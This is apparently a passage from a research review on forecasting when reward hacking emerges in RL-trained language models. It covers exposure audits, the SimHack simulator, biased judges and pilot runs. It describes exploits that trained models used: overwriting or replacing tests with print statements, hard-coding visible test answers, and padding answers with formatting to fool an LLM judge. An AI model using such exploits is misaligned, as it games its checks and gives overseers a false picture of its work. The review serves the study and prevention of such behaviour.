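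Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without this fine-tuning hacked anyway. One of them, with 3 billion parameters, changed the puzzle's target number to something it could compute, while a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters overwrote the test. The models differ in size, so fine-tuning may not fully explain why their exploits differed, but it could well determine which exploit a policy uses as well as how soon. If so, a developer has to measure propensity after the last round of fine-tuning, because earlier measurements may point to the wrong exploit.

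Lyu and colleagues concede that seeding doesn't model how exploits emerge spontaneously. Natural exploits may still be common enough to matter at scale, even though the unseeded runs showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as in those runs. If their policy had written junk answers as rarely as the unseeded 1.5-billion-parameter one did, it would have produced about 400 by iteration 450, when the hacking began. That total is within the range of 234 to 804 rewarded responses after which patterns took off in the seeded main runs. The match may be a coincidence, since the policies differ, the judge would have rejected some of those answers, and each response counts for less in a larger batch.

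Testing exposure without seeding would require hacking that arises naturally and a way to measure very small propensities, and both are hard to get. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. In another project, EleutherAI tried to estimate rare propensities with *importance sampling*. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to an exploit, counted the exploits, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself.

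EleutherAI's method, which starts the model off with thoughts of cheating, greatly underestimated the early exploit rate. At the first checkpoint it gave about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. Most of the early exploits seem to have been accidental, with no mention of cheating in the reasoning, so the method missed them. The trend over the first few checkpoints did perfectly separate the exploit types that later became common from those that didn't. But the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI also worries that the task was too easy.

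### Exploits that nobody listed

Lyu and colleagues could compute exposure only because they had a list of 14 patterns. All 14 are junk answers that replace the work, whereas many real exploits, such as padding and flattery, accompany an honest attempt.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a natural case of this kind. Su trained four models with four mixes of rewards, 16 runs in all, without looking for hacking. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model's scores from a GPT-4o judge rose sharply after about 400 steps. In a later check on factual questions, the judge accepted 31% of the model's answers, but only 7% contained the right answer. The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context:".

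When Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content, the judge's scores for those answers rose by 7 to 13 points. A probe for formatting would therefore have flagged all 12 runs that used this judge for factual questions, and 11 of those warnings would have been false alarms. This fits the idea that the policy's own habits matter, but Su didn't measure propensity before training, and a single hacked run can't confirm it.

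For exploits that accompany honest work, another measurement may predict onset better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one artificial bias at a time, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight such setups, and it exploited the bias in six. During the first 60 steps, they measured how strongly the rewarded feature was associated with good answers. Hacking started between steps 68 and 116 in the three setups with the strongest association, and only at steps 460 and 478 in the two with the weakest. This is probably because training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking in the other two setups to the rarity of the feature, which is consistent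 with propensity mattering as well. Their measurement requires some training, so it suits a short pilot run rather than an audit beforehand.

Exploits that nobody thought to list are harder to predict. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with access only to the prompts, the responses and the judge's verdicts cannot detect wrong answers that the judge accepts, however much of this data it has. Detecting them requires an independent check of correctness. A developer with such a check could skip the list, sample responses from the starting policy, have the judge grade them, and look at every answer that the judge accepts and the check rejects. Their share of all responses is the combined exposure of the policy's exploits plus the rate of honest mistakes that the judge missed. This would catch an unlisted exploit that the policy already produces fairly often. As in any other pilot, the number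 of samples limits how rare an exploit it can catch.

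## Forecasting when hacking takes over from smaller runs

Exposure predicted well which exploit would come first, but only roughly when its use would start to rise quickly. SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to small reference runs, predicts the timing directly.

### The training data

The reward in these experiments comes from LeetCode programming test suites with a deliberate loophole, not from a learned reward model. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the policy can game. In the *overwrite* version, the loophole is the run_tests() function described earlier, which the policy can write itself. In the *lazy* version, the weaker check runs only the examples shown in the prompt, so the policy can hard-code their answers.

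Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters in 325 runs, which produced over 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. All but 20 runs used the overwrite version. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting policy, prompt order and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. Onset here is the step at which the hacking rate reaches 50%, or the final step if the run never reaches that rate.

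### One simulated step

The simulator leaves out the model's parameters altogether. For each prompt, it stores the probability that a response is correct, a hack or something else. The starting values come from sampling the untrained policy, 1,024 times per prompt in the overwrite version. A simulated step then goes like this:

1. The recipe determines which prompts come next, normally 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each.
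2. The simulator draws an outcome for each rollout at random, using that prompt's probabilities. Suppose one prompt yields one correct answer, three hacks and twelve other responses.
3. It computes advantages as GRPO would. If the correct answer and the hacks each earn 3.5 points and the rest earn 0.5, the four successes each get an advantage of about 1.7.
4. It adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch. The hacks in this example can therefore raise the hacking rate on unrelated problems.

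For the last step, the simulator tracks the logarithm of each behavior's probability relative to "other". If training has shifted that logarithm by $\Delta_t$ so far, the next value is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate, and $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the outcomes just drawn. The term $b_t$ is a direct push, while $A_t$ makes the push depend on how far the prompt has already moved. (The full version also smooths the updates over several steps.)

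On another prompt, the policy might be correct 10% of the time and hack 1% of the time. If the step adds 0.1 to the logarithm for correct answers and 0.5 to the logarithm for hacks, the probabilities rise to 10.9% and 1.6%. After ten such steps, hacks make up 56% of responses and correct answers still make up about 10%.

Deng and colleagues estimated the sizes of these pushes from the small reference runs. Each prompt has a short list of numbers for how strongly it influences other prompts and another for how strongly it responds to them, and they chose the values that best fit the behavior seen at each step. Because the outcomes are random draws, repeated simulations of one recipe give a distribution of onsets.

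### The test against real runs

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one random prompt order. They then used it to predict onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times. They had also done ten real training runs with each recipe.

The comparison method used the median onset of five of a recipe's ten real runs to predict the median of the other five. SimHack predicted onset for the same held-out runs without seeing any training of the larger model. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the runs.

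| | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The measure in the last row penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early, so it matters to a developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over in most runs. SimHack is barely ahead on this measure, and for the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt, the real runs did much better (0.038 against 0.144).

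One recipe, which used a lower learning rate, also makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because none of its runs reached 50% hacking, so the final step counted as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack was still closer on six of the remaining seven recipes.

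### Why one pilot run says little about timing

A simulation fitted to a smaller model can predict onset better than real runs of the right model because runs of the same recipe vary a lot. Although they start from the same policy and use the same settings, chance determines which responses they sample, and an early hack on an influential prompt can bring onset forward. The median of five runs is therefore a noisy estimate. SimHack averages over 100 simulated runs and is fitted to every step of its reference runs, not just to ten onset times.

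The published errors give a rough estimate of how much the onset of hacking varies between runs of the same recipe. If onsets follow a bell curve, an average gap of 26.9% between the medians of two sets of five runs implies a standard deviation of about 45% of the typical onset. A single run's onset would then differ from the typical one by about 35% on average. So if a developer runs the exact target recipe once and hacking takes over at step 200, it could plausibly take over at step 130 or step 300 in the next run.

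The same variation limits what the test can show about SimHack. Under the bell-curve assumption, even predicting each recipe's true median would give an error of about 19%, because the held-out median comes from only five runs. SimHack's error of 12.9% is lower than that, so some of its success is probably luck.

A single pilot without hacking can be even less informative. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports pilots of a method for preventing reward hacking. These ran for 768 to 3,072 training steps, mostly with one run per setting, while the original experiments used about a million steps. The pilots with a learned approval signal showed no hacking, but according to the paper, the agents may have trained too little, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

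### How the recipe changes onset

Hacking took over earlier when Deng and colleagues drew more rollouts per prompt. If the policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 responses, the exploit appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64. When every other response in the group fails, GRPO also gives the exploit a larger advantage in the larger group, about 7.9 compared with 3.9. After averaging over the group, quadrupling the rollouts roughly doubles the exploit's expected contribution to each update.

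This partly answers a question left open by the exposure experiments, which used only one batch size. With more rollouts per prompt, hacking starts earlier even though the exploit's starting share of the batch is the same, so that share alone can't predict when hacking will start.

The learning rate matters too. In the recipe where both methods had zero error, the learning rate was less than half the usual one, and hacking apparently never took over. But a lower learning rate also slows learning of the real task, so a later onset isn't necessarily an improvement. A better comparison is how well the policy does the real task when hacking takes over.

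Deng and colleagues made this comparison for prompt order. They designed various orders meant to delay hacking, used SimHack to choose four, and trained with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest, correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders. However, they didn't train with any of the orders SimHack had rejected, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from SimHack's selection rather than from the designs themselves.

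### Onset with a biased judge

SimHack's planted loophole gives the same reward as an honest solution. Wang and colleagues studied a case closer to a flawed reward model by giving a judge one artificial bias at a time. In their environment, CHERRL, an ordinary judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature. The tasks were instruction following (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench).

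The researchers defined onset as the point where the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature was common enough among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. For one bias, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the choice of thresholds alone can move onset by 142 steps.

They measure how closely a feature goes with good work using an *odds ratio*, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

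| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Friendly closing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is about −0.83. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the order of the three early onsets could easily be chance. The gap between those onsets and the onsets in the self-praise runs is much harder to attribute to chance.

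They also varied the size of the bonus for two of the biases. The table gives the onset, with the odds ratio in parentheses.

| Feature | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words (HealthBench) | 133 (0.79) | 91 (0.91) | 70 (0.87) |
| A fixed format (VerInstruct) | 316 (0.88) | 301 (0.86) | 262 (0.95) |

A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that features with lower odds ratios take longer to exploit at every bonus size, but with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the fixed format had the higher odds ratio and took more than twice as long to exploit.

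The format probably spread slowly because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked for each feature, the policy produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. Even after the format had reached 20% of answers, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%, whatever the bonus. A developer who wants to forecast onset for a biased judge should also measure how reliably the policy produces the rewarded feature when asked.

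### Does the starting rate predict onset?

Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more often before training can reach onset much later than one that hacks less often. Other experiments seem to contradict this.

The clearest example is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect. Its researchers had a model with 1 billion parameters write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The more often the model used the word before training, the sooner that word appeared in half of the stories.

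| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Step at which it reached half |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Khalifa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Countdown-Code, their environment of arithmetic puzzles with editable tests. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, 5%, 10% or 20% of which showed cheating, and then trained them with the same reinforcement learning setup. All three models started hacking latest when 5% of the examples showed cheating. For one model, the percentage affected only when hacking started, since it ended up hacking about 80% of the time in every case.

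But these experiments kept the model and task fixed and varied little besides the starting rate. Prime Intellect also held the starting rate fixed, by always rewarding the word "silver", and varied the task, which shifted onset just as clearly. The visible task was to write text that met a list of requirements. When the model earned task reward only by meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, the word took over at step 38. When there were seven requirements and the model got partial credit, which let it improve gradually, the word took over at step 77.

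A simple model of growth explains both results. Suppose training raises the log odds of hacking by a constant amount $g$ per step. An exploit with starting probability $p$ then reaches half of all responses after about

$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{g}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

steps. At a starting rate of 1%, this is $4.6/g$, and at 0.1% it is $6.9/g$. Making the exploit ten times rarer delays onset by only about half, while halving the growth rate doubles the time. A policy that hacks 1% of the time can therefore reach onset later than one that hacks 0.1% of the time, if its hacking grows half as fast.

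"Midnight" and "forgotten" both fit a growth rate of about 0.22 per step. At that rate, "copper" and "ocean" should have taken about 25 steps, but they took almost twice as long. One likely reason is that a batch of 128 stories contained either word less than once on average at the start, so many early updates had nothing to reinforce.

The growth rate isn't constant. It can even be negative in Moya and colleagues' theory, so a high starting rate doesn't guarantee that hacking will grow.

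Countdown-Code has examples of this. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, even after fine-tuning on data with 1.2% cheating, which led other models to hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time when Khalifa and colleagues trained it without fine-tuning, but leveled off at about 19% after fine-tuning on data with 5% cheating. The other 95% of that data showed how to solve the puzzles, which may have made honest answers more common from the start.

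SimHack's lazy version shows that the most common way to pass a weak check isn't necessarily the one that spreads during training. Among responses that passed only the visible examples, ordinary buggy code was fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate during training.

A developer can therefore use the starting rate to compare exploits within one planned run, as exposure does, or to see whether a new batch of fine-tuning data has made an exploit more likely. To compare recipes or models, the developer also needs to estimate the growth rate, which requires running some training.

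In the silver experiment, hacking took over at step 47 even when the visible task was so easy that the model always got full marks, but in the exposure experiments there was no exploitation on easy problems. This is probably because "silver" earns a bonus on top of the marks for an honest answer, whereas the junk answers in the exposure experiments replace the honest answer and so gain little when honest answers already pass. Easy prompts are therefore poor protection against exploits that can accompany good work.

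### Updating the forecast during training

Developers can also use a run's checkpoints to forecast when hacking will start. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. Two other language models graded the answers, and the score was the share of hacks on which the coding model did well on all three questions.

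This score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the model was hacking at least 25% of the time in two consecutive evaluations. It also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with low scores averaged 5% hacking 20 steps later, while those with high scores averaged 37%. The comparison used 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

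Beigi and colleagues also switched a hacking model to the true reward for 80 steps. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, while its score barely changed. When they restored the flawed reward, the hacking rate rose back above 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A policy that has learned an exploit before may therefore start hacking early in a run, even if its hacking rate is low at the start.

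### What SimHack needs in advance

SimHack's forecasts depend on information that a developer may not have. The target recipe has to draw its prompts from the same pool as the reference runs, because the simulator learns separate numbers for each prompt. The hack also has to occur in the small model, because otherwise the simulator can't learn how it spreads from the reference runs.

The forecast can also depend on what the exploit detector counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues counted failed attempts to rig the tests. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the policy could edit its tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits were often worse than chance at recognizing attempts, successful or not. A simulator fitted to such a detector's output could miss hacking while the policy is still learning to do it.

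Estimating the starting probabilities takes a lot of sampling. The overwrite version uses 1,024 responses to each of 992 prompts, or about a million in total. That is roughly 20 times as many as the larger model produces in an average training run with default settings. The 133 GPU-hours for the reference runs don't include this sampling, so a developer would probably have to compare more than three recipes before the method saves compute. Even with this many samples, some prompts may show no hacks at all, and the simulator then has to use an assumed small starting probability.

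The main test also covers only one loophole and two small models from the same family, one seven times the size of the other. Deng and colleagues tried the lazy version on only one recipe, using a new simulator fitted to lazy runs. They didn't test whether a simulator fitted to one loophole can predict onset for another.

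## Exploits that need more steps, stronger policies or longer tasks

The forecasts by Deng and colleagues depended on an exploit that had already appeared in the small runs. But an exploit can be missing from a pilot because training stops too early, the policy isn't capable enough, or the tasks are too short.

### Hacks that start after the pilot stops

Prime Intellect's story-writing experiments show how much a short run can miss. In each 100-step run, a 1-billion-parameter model was secretly rewarded for using a particular word. The full results cover the four words from the last section plus a very common one and a very rare one.

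| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Step at which it reached half | Caught by a 20-step pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | Yes |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | Yes |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | Yes |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | No |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | No |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Not reached (47.7% at step 100) | No |

The pilot probably wouldn't have shown early signs of the last three either. In the runs that rewarded "silver", the word appeared in almost no responses at first, then rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps. If "copper" spread the same way, it was still close to its starting rate at step 20.

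Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied within a group of responses. This variance peaked within two steps of when "silver" passed half. The peak can't serve as an early warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half.

A developer who isn't counting the rewarded word might still notice side effects, but these help least with exploits that fit easily into the model's usual output. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points (the share of stories with "iron" rose by 20 points), apparently because the model switched to a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, since copper keys and copper-colored leaves fit easily into a forest story.

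Prime Intellect concludes that RL can still learn rare hacks, but more slowly. The data support this only down to about one story in 640. All the published starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. A run might never learn a much rarer exploit. If the policy produces it once in 100,000 responses, a run of this size has only about a 12% chance of containing it at all. In practice, an exploit can be too rare for a run to learn, but the threshold depends on the length of the run, so it is lower for the full run than for the pilot.

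### A retreat that looks like a clean result

Hacking can also decline and then return. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The setup used the same rewards as SimHack's overwrite version and also let the policy rewrite the function that tested its code, though the prompt never suggested doing so.

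Both models went through the same sequence with each of five random seeds:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The policy wrote new checks that its own solution couldn't pass.
- Until about step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- After that, it went back to rewriting the tests, but now it replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass. Successful hacks soon dominated.

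A pilot that ended at step 20 would have stopped while attempts to hack were becoming less common, so extrapolating from it would have made the prediction worse.

A developer who counts only successful hacks in such a pilot could miss the problem, because these were uncommon throughout the first 20 steps. Failed attempts were frequent from the first step, so logging attempts would have exposed the problem if the detector could recognize them. But Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful exploits often miss attempts.

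An exposure audit could also have underestimated exposure here. If it treated all test rewriting as one exploit, it would have found a high propensity but a low success rate, and so a modest exposure. The print-statement version succeeds far more often, so an audit would have to list it separately.

Wu and Tang suggest that the policy learned what a passing output looks like from its attempts at honest work, and that this improved its hacks. They didn't test this explanation. Another possibility is that training amplified a few print-statement rewrites that turned up early by chance.

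On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did return. Stricter limits on how many correct responses could count toward each update, tested at values from 50 down to 10, shortened the retreat from hacking and brought on successful hacking sooner in both models. A shortage of reward for honest solutions therefore seems to drive the return to hacking, and a developer who piloted Phi-4-mini on the easier mix would have been wrongly reassured about the harder one.

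Prime Intellect saw something similar when it added a rule that no word contain the letter "v". The model hacked more, even though "silver" breaks that rule, because the rule made the visible task harder to improve on. So a developer who adds a rule after a pilot shows no hacking may need to run the pilot again, even if the rule forbids the exploit.

### Policies too weak to hack

The standard source on capability is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed proxy rewards and trained small neural networks from scratch in four simulated environments (highway traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). In their main experiments, they varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the number of training steps in Riverraid, the precision of actions in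 traffic, and the quality of observations in the COVID simulation.

Larger networks ended up with lower true reward under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behavior. In one traffic simulation, a controller drove some of the cars trying to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. A pilot with a small network would not have revealed this exploit.

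Another pilot is to check whether proxy and true reward agree on an early checkpoint's behavior. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards in the first 1% of training and again at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. It was usually strongly positive at both points, even where the policy ended up hacking, though it was negative in the merging example. The check still has some value, since very highly correlated proxies didn't lead to hacking.

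One Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, looked harmless across network sizes. But as training went on, the true reward rose at first and then fell. So a proxy that works with a larger policy may still fail in a longer run.

Beigi and colleagues provide a comparison more relevant to language models. They ran the training described in the last section, with its three loopholes in the tests, on Qwen2.5-Coder models of several sizes. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked 8% of the time, the 7-billion model 48%, and the 14-billion model 65%.

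A steady rise fits these results as well as the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. Both increases are about 17 or 18 percentage points per doubling in model size, and finding a threshold would require testing more models between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Either way, a pilot on the smallest model would have understated hacking in the largest by a factor of eight.

Two results seem to conflict with this, probably because even the smaller policies in those experiments already had the skills the exploits required. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected overoptimization, and transfer from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters succeeded in SimHack.

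Model size made little difference when the hack was using a rewarded word, which takes almost no skill. With no system message, use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 64 in Prime Intellect's 1-billion-parameter model and at step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. With one system message, the larger model hacked later than the smaller one (step 53, compared with step 41), and with another it didn't hack within 100 steps. Prime Intellect takes these two results as evidence that larger models hack more slowly, but the 12-step gap could easily be chance, because the step at which hacking began varied widely between repeated runs in the SimHack data.

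Capability alone doesn't make a policy hack, however. EleutherAI used reinforcement learning to try to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters hack coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Across many training setups, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

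These models were about as large as the ones that hacked heavily in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. The loopholes may explain the difference in hacking. Beigi and colleagues used one test setup with the same three loopholes throughout, so a trick learned on one problem would also work on the next. EleutherAI gave each kind of exploit its own flawed grader, and its researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another.

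In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI measured models' ability to hack separately from their tendency to do it. It fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. A developer who piloted on Qwen could have wrongly concluded that a run with GPT-OSS was safe from hacks, even though Qwen is the larger model.

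This also suggests that a pilot could, with little extra work, tell the planned policy to look for exploits and record which ones it finds. This test would show which exploits the policy can find when asked, but not whether it would use them unasked. It could also miss some exploits, since a few types only appeared after fine-tuning.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against inferring an effect of size from hacking rates in different models, because the models also differ in training, architecture and prompting. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining but exploited 0.6% and 13.9% of the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. A pilot policy as large as the planned one could therefore be as misleading as a smaller pilot if its earlier training was different from the planned policy's.

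### Longer tasks

Most evidence on long tasks comes from agents that have already been trained. It can show whether exploits become more common as tasks get longer, but not whether training would then make agents use them more often.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately, and hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

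Nearly all agents scored very high on the visible tests, but the gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, since the fitted trend has an $R^2$ of 0.21. Still, a pilot on short programs would have missed the largest gaps.

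Few of these failures were deliberate exploits. More often, an agent built features that passed their own tests but didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from a join of two tables.

The most blatant exploit came from an agent asked to write a C compiler. Its program looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. This resembles a best-of-n pilot in which the exploit appears, and a developer who read the winning program would have found it.

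Stronger models had smaller gaps in these experiments, whereas larger models hacked more in Beigi and colleagues' training runs. The two studies probably measured different things. Most of the SpecBench gap consists of shoddy work that the visible tests fail to catch, and stronger models produce less of it. Exploits that take skill should become more common as policies improve. A pilot with a weak policy can therefore raise false alarms about careless code and miss exploits that the policy can't yet carry out.

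Further rounds of revision by the agent didn't reliably close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues found that the worst gaps persisted and often grew. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

SpecBench compares different programs, so the kind of program varies along with the length. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* varies length more directly by linking one to seven tasks into a chain, where each task needs the files from the one before. Across 13 models, exploits were uncommon in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off.

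Length may not have caused the jump, because in every family of tasks, the fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data or limits the agent can't test beforehand. The sample is also small. With five chains per model at each length, the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65.

The benchmark also includes chains of much simpler tasks, which cost less to run. The exploit rate on these chains also rose with length, but was only 2.3% at length five. A pilot using these simpler tasks could therefore show that longer tasks bring more exploits but underestimate how many.

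Difficulty may matter more than length. In harder versions of the benchmark's tasks, an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited more often. But these versions also had tighter time limits and misleading extra files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* helps separate difficulty from length. It made Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks, which lengthens the solution, and Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game. The hacking rate generally rose with difficulty in both.

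In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a rare example of a pilot followed by a larger test on very long tasks. They built 20 software tasks on which agents used an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. Before accepting a task, they typically ran three trials with leading agents and had a separate agent search for ways to cheat. They then fixed the exploits they found. Agents still tried to exploit the environment or the tests in 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts that followed. Some of these efforts to cheat took 30 to 40 steps or more, and none of the long ones earned reward.

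Three trials alone would have been a weak pilot, because if 13.8% of trials contain an attempt, a set of three would contain none about 64% of the time. The cheating agent may have found most of what the trials missed, but Desai and colleagues ran no version of the tasks without these checks, so it is hard to judge how much the agent helped.

### Estimating exploits too rare to see

More steps, a stronger policy and longer tasks all make a pilot more expensive. Another approach is to estimate how likely an exploit is before it appears in ordinary samples. By the rule of three, even 10,000 samples without an exploit are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.03%, so ruling out much rarer exploits requires a better method than direct sampling.

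EleutherAI's importance sampling, mentioned earlier, starts the policy's reasoning with words that tend to lead to an exploit. The researchers took these openings from a *donor*, a copy of the policy fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. When the donor then reasoned about a problem, its thoughts often led toward the exploit but still read like the original policy's. With $m$ sampled openings, the estimated exploit rate is

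$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the $i$th response is an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the policy would write the opening $y_i$ by itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the donor would.

Suppose the policy starts with "I could fool the checker" once in a million responses, the donor does so once in ten, and half of the responses that start this way are exploits. Each exploit found after that opening counts as 0.00001 of an exploit. On average, the estimate is one in two million, which is the correct rate for exploits that begin this way. But suppose the policy also produces the exploit once in 10,000 responses after ordinary reasoning that the donor never writes. The estimate leaves these exploits out, so it is about 200 times too low.

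Something like this happened in practice. The table compares the estimates with direct sampling at successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. (The impossible 140% shows how noisy the method is, since a few openings can carry most of the weight.) The estimates became roughly accurate only when exploits were common enough to count directly. Direct sampling found no exploits of four types, generally the more complicated ones, until checkpoint 25. Importance sampling gave nonzero estimates for these types from the start, but the estimates fell by a factor of about 800 between checkpoints 6 and 15, even though the model later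 learned the exploits.

Trends in the estimates were more useful than their levels. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether the rate of each exploit type would ever exceed 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 with those up to about step 14. When the openings came from a donor in a different model family, it was only 0.63 and 0.82, respectively.

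This is weak evidence that the method would work as a pilot, because of the supervised fine-tuning and the easy prediction task mentioned earlier. In reinforcement learning, the policy must find an exploit by itself before training can reinforce it. The method also can't cover an exploit that nobody has thought of, because the donor needs examples to train on.

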